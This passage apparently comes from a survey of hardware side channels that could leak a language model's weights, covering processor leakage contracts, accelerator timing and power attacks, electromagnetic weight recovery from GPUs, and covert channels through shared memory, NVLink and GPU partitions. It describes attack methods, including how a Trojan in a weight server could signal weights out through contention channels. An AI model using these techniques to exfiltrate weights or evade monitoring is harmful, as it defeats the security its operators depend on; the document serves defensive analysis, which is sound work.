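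The table shows results for six designs against an attacker who sees when each instruction finishes. Precision is the share of program pairs with different contract traces that the attacker could actually tell apart, so a low figure means the contract overstates what leaks to this attacker.

| Processor | Hours | Precision | What the contract exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | 45 | 0.998 | Control flow |
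| DarkRISCV, three stages | 24 | 0.999 | Control flow |
| Sodor, two stages | 3 | 0.998 | Control flow |
| Ibex, standard small version | 25 | 0.999 | Also whether a divisor is zero, the type and alignment of memory accesses, and the use of certain multiply instructions |
| Ibex with a one-line cache | 24 | 0.579 | Much the same as standard Ibex, plus the full address of every load |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | 28 | 0.999 | The same as standard Ibex, plus the logarithm of a multiplication's second operand |

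The cached Ibex reveals only whether a program uses the same address twice in a row. LeaSyn can choose only from a list of possible leaks that a person supplies. That list had no entry for repeated addresses, so LeaSyn had to expose every load address.

The last row would be a serious problem for inference, because if a weight is the second operand, its logarithm reveals roughly how large it is. Swapping the operands would help only in a model's first layer, because in later layers the other operand also depends on the weights. The standard Ibex has a constant-time multiplier that avoids this leak.

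### Testing where no proof is available

When a design is too large to verify, researchers can search for contract violations instead. Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, simulated two copies of a processor side by side, running the same random program on different data. Their tool favours programs that make the internal registers of the two copies differ in new ways. They tested Rocket, a simple processor, and BOOM, which executes instructions out of order and speculates. On BOOM, exploring more of these differences uncovered violations faster.

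Geier and colleagues left multiplication out of these experiments. With it included, the multipliers' variable timing produced violations almost immediately, which would have hidden subtler leaks. Anyone running inference on such a processor would therefore need a contract that lists multiplication operands, so the weights would appear in the trace.

Manufacturers don't publish the designs of most commercial processors, so outsiders can't simulate them. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that tests finished chips instead. The tool generates random programs and pairs of inputs, and uses an emulator to find pairs with the same contract trace. It runs each of these pairs on the real chip and measures which parts of the level-1 data cache the program used. If the measurements differ within a pair, the chip has leaked something that the contract doesn't allow.

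Suppose a program reads entry *y* of a table only if *y* is less than 10. If *y* is 20 in one run and 30 in another, the program should skip the read both times, so the traces match. A processor that wrongly predicts that *y* is less than 10 will briefly read entry 20 in the first run and entry 30 in the second, leaving the cache in different states.

Revizor rediscovered several known kinds of speculative leak, including Spectre, on two generations of Intel processors, taking less than two hours on average to find each one. It also found a new, minor variant in which the duration of a variable-time instruction affected the contents of the cache. On one chip, it showed that memory writes can change the cache before the processor has committed to them, contrary to an assumption behind some proposed defences.

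A confirmed violation proves that the chip breaks the contract, but finding none is only weak evidence that the chip complies. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that a leak stays hidden if the tests never trigger the relevant kind of speculation, and that nobody can measure how much of a closed chip's behaviour the tests have covered. Revizor checks for traces in only one cache, so it could also miss a leak that shows up elsewhere. Reineke reports that later work by a team including three of Revizor's four authors found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

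### The gap to commercial processors

In his October 2026 tutorial, Reineke concludes, "Current verification techniques do not scale to complex commercial processors." He thinks that even the manufacturers, who have the designs, probably can't use the present algorithms on chips this complex. LeaSyn took 45 hours on one of the two-stage processors, even though that processor had no cache and LeaSyn ran on a machine with 64 cores and 512 GB of memory.

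Some methods can handle larger designs, but they produce less useful contracts. VeloCT, another tool that Reineke surveys, can analyse BOOM by finding a set of instructions that are safe to use on secrets. The resulting contract excludes all branches and memory accesses, even those that involve only public data. Inference programs could not comply, because they have to loop over the weights and load them from memory.

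Reineke suggests that designers could build processors to satisfy a contract by construction, as a possible alternative to developing better algorithms. Granite's separate contracts for components could support this approach, but Granite has been demonstrated only on small processors. For the server processors on sale today, a leakage contract remains an assumption that testing can refute but cannot confirm.

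## Accelerator time, power and emissions that depend on weight values

Language models usually run on hardware built to multiply matrices. Some of this hardware is on separate chips, such as GPUs, and some is part of the main processor. For example, Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) is a unit inside each core of recent Xeon server processors. A single AMX instruction multiplies two blocks of numbers, each with up to 16 rows of 64 bytes.

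Designers want this hardware to do as much arithmetic as possible for each watt. Several energy-saving features also make its speed depend on the numbers it processes or on how recently a program used it:

- *Zero skipping* avoids the work of multiplying by zero, so blocks with many zeros may finish sooner.
- *Power gating* cuts the power to an idle unit. The next instruction that needs the unit has to wait for it to start up again.
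- *Frequency scaling* lowers the clock speed when the chip draws too much power or gets too hot. Power draw depends on the data, so the clock speed can too.

On such hardware, the dense multiplication loop shown earlier can leak even though its branches and addresses are the same for every set of weights.

### Finding zero weights on Intel AMX

In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed AMX on a Xeon server processor. A program of 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when the blocks contained no zeros, 45,953 when half the numbers were zeros, and 38,747 when all of them were. The difference remained when the team fixed the processor's clock frequency, so ordinary frequency scaling did not explain it. They inferred that AMX does something like zero skipping.

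They then attacked a single-layer neural network. The attacker, an unprivileged program on the same server, sent inputs to the network and timed the replies. A nonzero input takes extra time only if the weight it is multiplied by is also nonzero. The attacker therefore sent a random pattern of zeros and nonzeros, then the opposite pattern, and noted which took longer.

Suppose only the middle two of four weights are nonzero. The input pattern (5, 5, 5, 0) requires two multiplications with no zero operand, while (0, 0, 0, 5) requires none, so (5, 5, 5, 0) is slower. Over many rounds, the slower pattern has a nonzero number in each middle position more than half the time, compared with about half the time in each outer position.

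The success rate for 64 weights was 60 percent after 5 minutes and 100 percent after 50 minutes. But the attacker learned only which weights were zero, at most one bit per weight, while the 64 weights occupy 1,024 bits in a common 16-bit format. At the same rate, finding the zeros among a billion weights would take about 1,500 years, and the attacker still wouldn't know the size or sign of any other weight. A dense model may also have very few weights that are exactly zero.

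The experiment favoured the attacker in other ways. A client of a single-layer network can choose the numbers multiplied by the weights, whereas a language model first converts the client's text into its own numbers. Dizani and colleagues could also measure the difference clearly only when AMX was "cold", meaning no program had used it recently. A busy weight server would probably keep it warm. The team suggests keeping it warm deliberately, which raised power consumption by 2.6 to 12.3 percent in their tests.

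A Trojan inside the server could use the same effect much more efficiently, because it can choose both numbers that AMX multiplies. It could send each bit by running 1,000 multiplications on either blocks of zeros or blocks with no zeros, a choice that would change the running time by about 15,000 cycles.

### Inferring retrieved data from response times

The activation function ReLU also produces many zeros while a network is running, and their positions depend on both the input and the weights. In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) used this effect to infer private data that a server looks up while answering a request, but they did not recover weights.

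In one test, an attacker tried to infer which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone. The attacker trained a classifier on response times, the network's answers and any non-sensitive inputs. The classifier identified the procedure 61 percent of the time on both AMX and Intel's general vector instructions (AVX), and 70 percent of the time on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU.

Asher and colleagues use random guessing, which would be right 10 percent of the time, as their baseline. This comparison probably overstates what timing contributes, since the answers and non-sensitive inputs may predict the procedure on their own. A test of different network sizes is more informative. With 336 parameters, the response times for the two groups were almost indistinguishable, and accuracy was about 50 percent. With about a million parameters, the times were far apart, and accuracy reached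 99 percent. The increase was not steady across the sizes in between.

The team reports that locking the clock frequency does not stop the leak, but the measurements they show at fixed frequencies are of energy rather than time. *THOR* provides more direct evidence that AMX's timing depends on operands at a fixed frequency.

On the A100, Asher and colleagues found that the time taken by the instruction that drives the Tensor Cores, the GPU's matrix units, differed by an average of 10,000 cycles depending on the operands. They describe this effect as weaker than the one on AMX because of the time spent moving data from outside the chip. Yet their attack was most accurate on the A100, which they attribute to more aggressive optimisation for zeros. They do not reconcile the two explanations, so it is unclear how strong the effect is on data-centre GPUs.

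Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the speed advantage is inherent in the optimisations. They recommended software defences. Neither company would therefore give the guarantee about multiplication that a constant-time proof for inference needs.

Turning off zero skipping would remove the cause, but Asher and colleagues estimate that it would raise the energy of each AMX operation by up to 25 percent and double the inference time. In their tests, padding every reply to the worst-case time added an average overhead of 7.2 percent. Padding hides the total time from a remote client but may not hide it from a co-tenant that can tell when the accelerator stops working.

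### Delays from power gating

In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) measured how long an AMX multiplication takes after the unit has been idle. It took about 50 cycles if a program had just used the unit, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer gaps. Neither changing the numbers being multiplied nor turning off Intel's automatic frequency boost affected these five levels. Power consumption fell in steps as the gaps grew longer, so the team concluded that the unit shuts down in stages.

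The delay reveals whether a program has used AMX recently. A co-tenant on the same core can let the AMX unit shut down, wait for the victim to run, and then time its own AMX instruction. If the instruction is fast, the victim used the unit.

This is informative when a program uses AMX only on certain paths, and the team found more than a dozen examples in popular machine-learning software. In tests, they identified the expert a model had chosen every time and detected whether an image classifier had exited early with 99.7 percent accuracy. The attack on expert routing requires that different choices cause different amounts of AMX work. Early exits and routing can also provide evidence of whether an input was in the training data, but none of these attacks recovered weights.

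Existing defences work better against this channel than against zero skipping. If a program used AMX at the same points for every set of weights, the unit's power state would not depend on the weights. An operating system could also reset the power state, as it would a cache, whenever it switches domains. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that powering AMX off at each switch would raise power consumption by 2 to 12 percent. The server maker Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants, but Dizani and colleagues found that their attack on zero weights still worked with it.

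Power gating can also amplify other leaks. Suppose the attacker times an AMX instruction to arrive just before the unit drops to a lower power level. If a cache miss delays the instruction by 200 cycles, it arrives after the drop and takes about 11,000 cycles longer. Some systems give programs only a coarse clock to hide small timing differences, but a difference this large would still be visible.

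### How power measurements reveal weights

A chip uses energy when its wires and registers switch between 0 and 1, so its power draw and the radio waves it emits depend slightly on the data. Researchers often approximate this effect using either the *Hamming weight* of a value, which is the number of 1s in its binary form, or the *Hamming distance* between two values, which is the number of bits that change when one replaces the other.

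To find a weight, the attacker measures power over many runs with different known inputs. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the power should vary across those inputs. The value whose predictions best match the measurements is probably the right one.

Suppose the weight is a whole number from 0 to 9, as in the toy server, and the inputs are 1, 2, 5 and 7. The table shows how many 1s the product contains for three guesses at the weight.

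| Guessed weight | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 5 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the chip draws the least power for inputs 1 and 2, more for 7 and the most for 5, then the guess of 3 fits and the other two do not. A weight of 6 would fit equally well, because doubling a number only shifts its binary digits. An attacker can tell such weights apart by also looking at the running total as the chip adds up the products.

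Noise from the rest of the chip is much stronger than the signal, so the attacker may need thousands or millions of measurements. The method is still efficient because it recovers the weights one at a time. For 1,000 weights with 256 possible values each, the attacker tests 256,000 guesses instead of 256¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

As in the attack on the SGX enclave, later layers are harder to recover, because the attacker needs the first layer to calculate what enters the second. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, note that errors in early weights distort the results for deeper layers.

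### Recovering weights from Nvidia GPUs

GPUs are difficult targets because they do many calculations at once and the timing varies between runs. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) report in *BarraCUDA* that earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered a network's architecture but not its weights. They recovered weights from two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones. They placed an electromagnetic probe close to the chip and used an identical device to learn where and when the chip leaked information.

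On the Jetson Nano, collecting the measurements, or traces, took 10 days and aligning them took another one or two. Mohammadi and colleagues put the number of traces at about 15 million. On the Orin Nano, each step took one day. The analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, a billion weights would take a single machine about 11,000 years, but the work is easy to divide among many machines. Horvath and colleagues consider models of moderate size well within reach of a well-resourced attacker. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

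These attacks targeted the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large models rely mainly on Tensor Cores, which produce more noise because they do more multiplications at once. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the first recovery of weights from Tensor Cores. The attack, which again used a probe next to the chip, recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network on the Jetson Orin Nano.

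The attack needed far fewer traces than the earlier one because it used the GPU's parallelism. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs. The team predicted the combined power draw of these multiplications instead of treating all but one as noise. They also combined signals that depended on the same weight at different moments. In one example, this identified the weight after little more than 10,000 traces.

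*Kraken* also tests a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an RTX 4090 desktop GPU. An antenna 100 centimetres away, behind a pane of glass, picked up signals that depended on the weights.

| Experiment | Device | Position of probe or antenna | Traces | What the team recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Next to the chip | About 15 million | Weights of an image network |
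| *Kraken*, image network | Jetson Orin Nano | Next to the chip | 100,000 or 300,000 on average (the paper gives both) | All 288 weights of the first layer |
| *Kraken*, language model | RTX 4090 | 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | One of three target weights |

The language-model result is exploratory. The team picked three weights and, for each, assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights, which left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The antenna was therefore detecting information about the weights, but an attacker would have identified only one of the three outright.

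Extending the attack to a whole language model would be much harder. The attack on the image network used inputs that were mostly zeros to isolate one weight at a time. An attacker cannot feed such inputs to a language model, because the model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the long-distance signal is "not yet practical". They point out that an attacker might need only a small share of the weights if a developer had made limited changes to a public model. A weight server would not have this weakness if its developer had trained its own model.

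### Identifying an architecture from sensor readings

The attacks on weights assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) obtained some of this information without a probe. Nvidia GPUs report their own power draw and temperature, and on many systems any user can read these figures. The team collected about seven readings per second for two minutes while transformers ran on an A40, another data-centre GPU.

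Larger models drew more power and heated the chip faster. A classifier used the readings to identify which of four families a language model belonged to, with an average accuracy of 89 percent. Within two of the families, it also identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel parts of a transformer layer) every time. The classifier's performance fell only slightly when other programs were running on the GPU.

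The classifier could identify only architectures it had seen in training. It did not recover any weights, and seven readings per second would be far too few for the method described above.

The sensor leak is also easier to close than the others. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose letting only administrators read the sensors. Nvidia told them that operators should disable sensor reporting for security-sensitive uses, including confidential computing and GPUs divided among several customers.

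Restricting the built-in sensors may not be enough on all hardware. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes attacks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. A tenant of a shared FPGA can build a power sensor from the chip's circuitry and use it to monitor other tenants.

### Why a cycle-level proof does not cover power

The circuit model behind the Salsa20 theorem records whether each wire carries a 0 or a 1 in each cycle, but not power use or radio emissions. The attacker in the theorem can therefore see the same signals at the same times in two runs that use different amounts of energy.

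Adding power to the attacker's observations would not extend the proof to power, because noninterference would then fail for any ordinary program that uses the weights. Suppose the leakage model counts how many bits change in each cycle, and a register containing 0 receives the weight. A weight of 3 (0011 in binary) changes two bits, and a weight of 7 (0111) changes three, so the observations differ as soon as the program loads the weight.

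Counting the 1s in a value also only approximates its effect on power use. Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues found in *Hertzbleed* (2022) that power use on Intel processors depended on the positions of the 1s as well as their number. A proof about bit counts could miss the effect of position.

### How Hertzbleed turns power into time

*Hertzbleed* shows that power differences can help even an attacker who can measure only time. Modern processors adjust their clock speed to stay within a power limit. In one test on an Intel desktop chip, the clock ran at 4.5 GHz for about 8 seconds under a heavy workload, then dropped to 3.9–4.0 GHz. Under a lighter workload, it ran at 4.5 GHz for about 10 seconds, then dropped to 4.0–4.1 GHz.

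The team then kept the instructions the same and changed only the data. With 16, 32 or 48 ones in a 64-bit register, the clock switched back and forth between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz. The more ones there were, the more time it spent at the lower speed. The effect on running time follows from a simple relation:

> running time in seconds = number of cycles ÷ clock frequency

A program that needs 4.4 billion cycles takes 1.000 seconds at 4.4 GHz and 1.023 seconds at 4.3 GHz. A proof that the program always takes 4.4 billion cycles would be correct in both cases, but a client that timed the program could tell the two cases apart.

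The clock responds to power averaged over milliseconds, or millions of cycles, so a single secret bit normally has too little effect to detect. Wang and colleagues overcame this in an attack on SIKE, a method for exchanging encryption keys. They constructed inputs for which one bit of the key determined whether the program calculated with zeros for the rest of its run. Calculating with zeros used less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. Over a network, they recovered full keys from constant-time implementations by Cloudflare and Microsoft in 36 and 89 hours, respectively.

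Both companies changed their code to block the attack. The changes reduced performance by 5 percent for Cloudflare and 11 percent for Microsoft, according to the Pwnie Awards' *The 2022 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2022). *Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, concludes that correctly written constant-time code can still leak through remote timing. The attack recovered cryptographic keys, so it does not show that the method would work on model weights. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the input that fills the rest of the calculation with zeros, but matrix multiplication draws a lot of power and uses the same weights repeatedly.

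Locking the clock at a speed the chip can sustain prevents this leak but reduces performance somewhat. A timing claim in seconds would then include the assumption that clock speed does not depend on secrets. Padding can also hide the timing difference from a remote client if it uses a constant-rate clock and allows for the processor's slowest speed. Padding measured in processor cycles would vary with the clock speed and leak again. Isolating security domains from each other poses a further problem, because the operating system cannot reset the chip's temperature at the end of a domain's turn.

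### Masking, power contracts and shielding

A chip's power use depends on the values it processes, so one defence is to make those values random. *Masking* splits each secret into two or more random shares that reveal nothing individually. For example, in arithmetic that wraps around at 256, a program can mask a weight of 7 by picking a random number, say 200, and storing the weight as 200 and 63, which add up to 263, or 7 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 5, the program multiplies each share separately and gets 232 and 59 after wrapping. These add up to 291, or 35 after wrapping, which is 7 × 5.

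Masking splits each weight into random shares, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the weight is. The average power draw from processing one share therefore doesn't depend on the weight. Masking also keeps zero-skipping hardware from detecting zero weights, because a share of a zero weight is no more likely to be zero than a share of any other weight.

An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, though this normally requires more traces. The program also has to generate new random shares regularly, because if it kept using 200 and 63, the attacker could recover each number separately and add them.

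Masking a large model's weights with two shares would double the multiplications and the amount of weight data to read. In later layers, the inputs depend on the weights and need masking too, so each multiplication becomes four. Activation functions can't simply be applied to each share separately, and floating-point numbers don't wrap around as the integers in the example do. Dizani and colleagues cite the extra time and power as reasons why masking suits AI workloads poorly.

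The hardware can also undo masking by bringing the shares together. Suppose a program masks the weight 7 (0111) by flipping the bits selected by a random number, 1010. The shares are then 1010 and 1101. If the second replaces the first in a register, three bits change, which is the number of 1s in 0111. Three bits change whatever the random number is, so the power draw again depends directly on the weight.

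A *power contract* addresses this problem by extending leakage contracts to power. For each instruction, it lists which values may jointly affect the power draw, such as the old and new contents of a register. The programmer keeps the shares of a secret out of the listed combinations, and the chip designer proves that the circuit creates no other combinations. The proof depends on a simplified model of how circuits use power, so shares that the programmer kept apart could still combine if two neighbouring wires influence each other in a way the model omits.

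It is unclear whether anyone has used masking or power contracts to protect inference in a data centre. Horvath and colleagues cite *MaskedNet* (2020), an accelerator whose designers presented it as the first inference hardware aimed at resisting power analysis. Horvath and colleagues also suggest that masking, or *shuffling* the order of operations, could significantly hinder attacks like theirs, but they test neither. A power contract for a data-centre GPU would require access to the chip's design, and proving it would probably involve the same problems of scale as proving a timing contract.

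Shielding is simpler because it leaves the software and the chip unchanged. Horvath and colleagues expect a metal enclosure to stop the long-distance signal. The enclosure would help much less against someone who can open it and place a probe on the chip, and it would not affect response times or the GPU's own sensor readings. An operator would still need to control physical access to the machines, as Nvidia advises.

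## Contention for shared memory and interconnects

Controlling physical access doesn't stop an attacker who rents part of the same machine from measuring the delays caused by contention with another program. These delays disappear as soon as that program stops using the shared resource.

Suppose a memory controller serves one request every 5 nanoseconds, and an attacker's read normally takes 800 nanoseconds. If the read arrives behind 20 of the weight server's requests, it takes 900 nanoseconds. Once the weight server stops sending requests, the queue empties within 100 nanoseconds and the attacker's reads take 800 nanoseconds again.

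Flushing at a domain switch can't prevent leaks through contention, because the programs run at the same time and there is nothing to flush. Cache colouring doesn't help either, since requests that miss the cache join the same queue whatever their colour. The seL4 timing proofs avoid the problem by assuming that only one domain runs at a time, but a server with several GPUs normally runs many programs at once.

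### Where two customers' requests meet

Cloud providers often give each customer a separate GPU, which has its own cores, caches and memory. But a GPU also uses host memory, the main memory of the machine, for instance when a model is too large for the GPU. A write from a GPU to host memory goes through these steps:

1. The GPU sends the write over PCIe, the standard link between a computer and its devices.
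2. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the address and checks that the GPU may use it. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache.
3. If the translation isn't in that cache, the IOMMU looks it up in page tables. These are also in host memory, so each lookup sends extra reads to the memory controller.
4. The memory controller queues the write and the page-table reads with everyone else's requests.

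Two customers with separate GPUs may also have separate PCIe ports and IOMMUs. In that case, the memory controller is the first component their requests share. On other machines, customers share hardware sooner, either through a link between their GPUs or because one GPU is divided between them.

### A timing channel between separate GPUs

*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a leak at the memory controller. The attacker is an ordinary user with one GPU, and the victim uses another. The attacker's program repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. It never accesses the victim's data or sends the victim a request.

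The delay depended mainly on how many different memory pages the victim used. When the victim wrote 4 GB per second across a large region, the attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer. When it wrote at the same rate to a small region, the read time hardly changed. The team attributes this difference to the IOMMU's cache, which can't hold all the translations a large region needs, so more page-table reads are required.

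Two controls support this account. In the first, turning off the IOMMU's translation removed the effect, and turning it back on restored it. The second used a server with two processor sockets, each with its own memory controller. A victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds to a typical 845-nanosecond read, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe the page-table reads directly, and that turning off translation may have changed other parts of the path.

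They used this effect in three attacks. In the first, a cooperating sender wrote to many pages to signal a 1 and paused to signal a 0. At 20 bits per second, a message of 512 random bits arrived without error, though later tests at that rate had error rates of 1 to 2 percent. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9 percent. The sender's traffic slowed the receiver to about 340 measurements per second, leaving about three for each bit.

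The other two attacks targeted a language model that wasn't set up to help the attacker. The model produced memory traffic for as long as it was generating a response, so the attacker could estimate the response's length. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means the estimates put the responses in exactly the right order.

The attacker could also detect refusals if the model's refusals were shorter than its answers. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on refusals and answers, was 0.955, for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Guessing would give 0.5. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gave 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs, and a third run failed. One model's refusals were as long as its answers, so the attacker couldn't tell them apart by duration.

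These results apply to favourable conditions. The attacker first had to work out where each response began and ended, which failed for about a third of fresh victim processes. The 0.99 figure excludes those failures and comes from tests in which the researchers set the response lengths. When the model decided when to stop, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. Responses less than about a second apart merged into one. The two attacks on language models worked only when host memory was already busy, although an attacker could create that load.

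A production system, vLLM with the LMCache extension, did not leak measurably in any of four configurations. It moved data to host memory in short bursts, with a low average rate. In synthetic tests, no leak was found below an average of about 2 GB per second. However, the production tests and the strongest attacks ran on different machines, so burstiness may not fully explain the result.

The attacks revealed facts about responses but recovered no weights, and the traffic that carried weights produced almost no signal. One victim kept some of its weights in host memory and streamed them to its GPU at about 8 GB per second, while writing about 1 GB per second back. In controlled tests, transfers to the GPU changed the attacker's read time by at most 3 nanoseconds, so the team attributes the leak to the writes back to host memory.

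The output-relative property for weights allows response length to leak, because the released text already reveals it. A customer whose prompts are confidential would still have reason to object.

### NVLink and the partitions of a single GPU

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, built a covert channel over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. The receiver repeatedly copied 256 bytes, the most that fits in one packet, and timed each copy. The sender copied data over the same link to signal a 1 and did nothing to signal a 0. The channel carried about 71,000 bits per second between V100 GPUs, with a 4.8 percent error rate, and about 61,000 between older P100s, with a 1.9 percent error rate.

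A passive attacker could also use these delays to identify which of 18 programs a victim was running, ten of which were training neural networks. Using timing alone, the best score on the V100 machine was 97 percent when the victim used two GPUs and 73 percent when it used eight. (The score, F1, combines missed and false identifications.)

*NVBleed* also reports a leak between virtual machines, but Zhang and colleagues attribute it to Nvidia's performance counters, which record how much data crosses the links. They say isolation between the virtual machines kept the attacker from causing contention directly. The counters are a storage channel, so a proof could cover this leak by including them in its model. Nvidia has released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters, but Zhang and colleagues note that major cloud providers let customers install older drivers.

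The team left NVSwitch and the A100's version of NVLink to future work. It is unclear whether contention on the links in current data-centre machines leaks as much.

Customers who share one GPU can contend for more hardware. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature, introduced with the A100, gives each customer a partition with its own cores, cache and memory. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023), which Song and colleagues cite, challenged this isolation through an address-translation cache that the partitions still shared.

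*PAGE404* (2026) exploited another shared component, the hardware that counts accesses to memory pages so that the system can move busy pages closer to the GPU. One partition could signal to another by evicting the other's counters. The channel carried 8,500 bits per second at a 1.5 percent error rate, or 15,500 at about 5 percent. A related attack estimated how many tokens a language model in another partition had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

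Translation caches and page counters hold leftover state, but flushing it when the GPU switches workloads would not protect MIG partitions, because they run at the same time. The hardware would have to divide these components between the partitions.

Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, measured which resources MIG divides among partitions on an H100. Each partition had its own share of the GPU's memory bandwidth, but all shared the link to the main processor. Even the smallest partition could fill this link when sending data to host memory. The partitions also shared a 700-watt power limit. When seven of them trained small language models at once, their combined draw exceeded the limit and the GPU lowered its clock speed. The researchers were studying efficiency and did not build an attack, but a Trojan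 could try to signal through the link or the power limit.

The fastest channels occur when two programs share the same GPU cores. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) tested this using a sharing mode called Multi-Process Service (MPS). In *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, Wang and Oswald (2024) describe MPS as unsuitable for separate customers, but an operator might still use it for several parts of its own server, one of which could contain a Trojan.

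The table compares the covert channels.

| Where the parties meet | Hardware | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Cores of one GPU | V100, A100, H100 | 20, 27 and 44 million |
| Partitions of one GPU | A GPU with MIG | 8,100 to 15,500 |
| NVLink | P100, V100 | 61,000 and 71,000 |
| Host memory controller | Blackwell workstation GPUs | 20 to 50 |

Newer hardware has not removed these channels. The channel through shared cores became faster with each hardware generation tested, and the one through host memory works on Nvidia's recent Blackwell GPUs.

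### Do these attacks reveal only coarse properties?

*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) presents software that scrambles the layout of a model's weights in GPU memory, so that someone who copies the raw memory can't easily reassemble the model. The paper leaves timing attacks out of scope and describes attacks based on congestion as "limited to coarse properties like model size or architecture".

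The evidence fits fairly well with the view that a passive observer can learn a model's size and architecture from contention, but not its weights. None of the contention attacks described here recovered a weight. Contention shows when data moves, roughly how much, and sometimes how many pages are involved. In a dense model, the program reads the same addresses in the same order whatever the weights are, so the traffic contains little information about their values. Contention can also reveal response lengths and refusals.

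It could also fail for models whose traffic depends on their weights. For example, if different GPUs hold different experts, the router's choices affect how much data crosses each link, so an observer might learn something about the router's weights. These studies did not test such an attack. A proof can't assume that an attack is impossible because none is known, but a specification could require that memory traffic not depend on the weights.

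A Trojan already has the weights and can choose its own memory traffic, so it doesn't need the model's normal traffic to reveal anything. Even the 20-bit-per-second channel could carry an exact 16-bit weight in under a second. Jain and colleagues assume that the serving software is trustworthy, so they don't claim to address this case. A developer that doesn't make this assumption can't rely on their assessment of timing attacks.

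### What a proof of each remedy would need

Encryption does not remove contention, because encrypted requests still take up time at a memory controller or on a link. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts transfers over PCIe and over NVLink within a protected group of GPUs, but does not protect the networks between racks. They say it also stops unauthorised code from reading GPU memory, but leaves the contents of that memory unencrypted. Wang and Oswald, by contrast, list memory encryption among the features of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Song and colleagues did not test their attack with confidential computing turned on.

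The simplest remedy is a dedicated machine. Jain and colleagues say that large-scale inference typically has one already, because the models are too big to share. A proof would need the following property:

> no memory controller, link or switch that the weight server uses also serves a program outside the server

This depends mostly on wiring and configuration, so the operator would establish it by inspecting them. The inspection has to include links that nobody intends to use, because in the *NVBleed* test across virtual machines, the leak appeared even though the link between the two customers' GPUs was idle.

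The server's own components also share hardware, even on a dedicated machine. Song and colleagues found that a program on the main processor could detect a GPU's memory traffic. If the network-facing software runs on the same machine as the model, a Trojan in the inference software could therefore slow the network-facing software, and a client might notice the delays. If the network-facing software ran on a separate machine, the two would no longer share a memory controller, but the Trojan could still delay the answers themselves.

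If domains have to share a machine, the operator can give each its own memory controller. In the two-socket test, this reduced the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. A proof would need two parts:

> every host-memory address used on behalf of a domain belongs to that domain's controller
>
> traffic at one controller never changes how long another takes

The first part resembles the rule that seL4 must touch only addresses in the running domain's partition, so similar methods might work. It must cover the page tables that the IOMMU reads, even though no program in the domain reads them directly. The second part is a claim about hardware, which the measurement supports but can't prove. Separate controllers do not reduce contention on NVLink or PCIe. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the arrangement reduces performance.

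Fixed bandwidth shares would let domains use the same controller or link. For two domains A and B, the hardware would have to guarantee:

> the time taken by each of A's requests depends only on A's own requests and the clock, whatever B does

Guaranteeing each domain a minimum bandwidth doesn't stop one domain from detecting another's activity. Suppose domains A and B share a link that carries 100 GB per second, and each is guaranteed at least 50. If A can use the whole link while B is idle, code in A can tell when B is active by measuring its own speed. The hardware therefore has to leave B's unused capacity empty. If the domains use the link in alternate time slots, each slot must also be long enough for the slowest request, or one domain's request could delay the other's.

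Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) appears to come close to strictly partitioning bandwidth for the GPU's own memory, but not for the link to the CPU. Heiser and colleagues pointed out that Intel's control of memory bandwidth is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues report that NVLink hardware doesn't support the dynamic partitioning used in one proposed defence for single GPUs.

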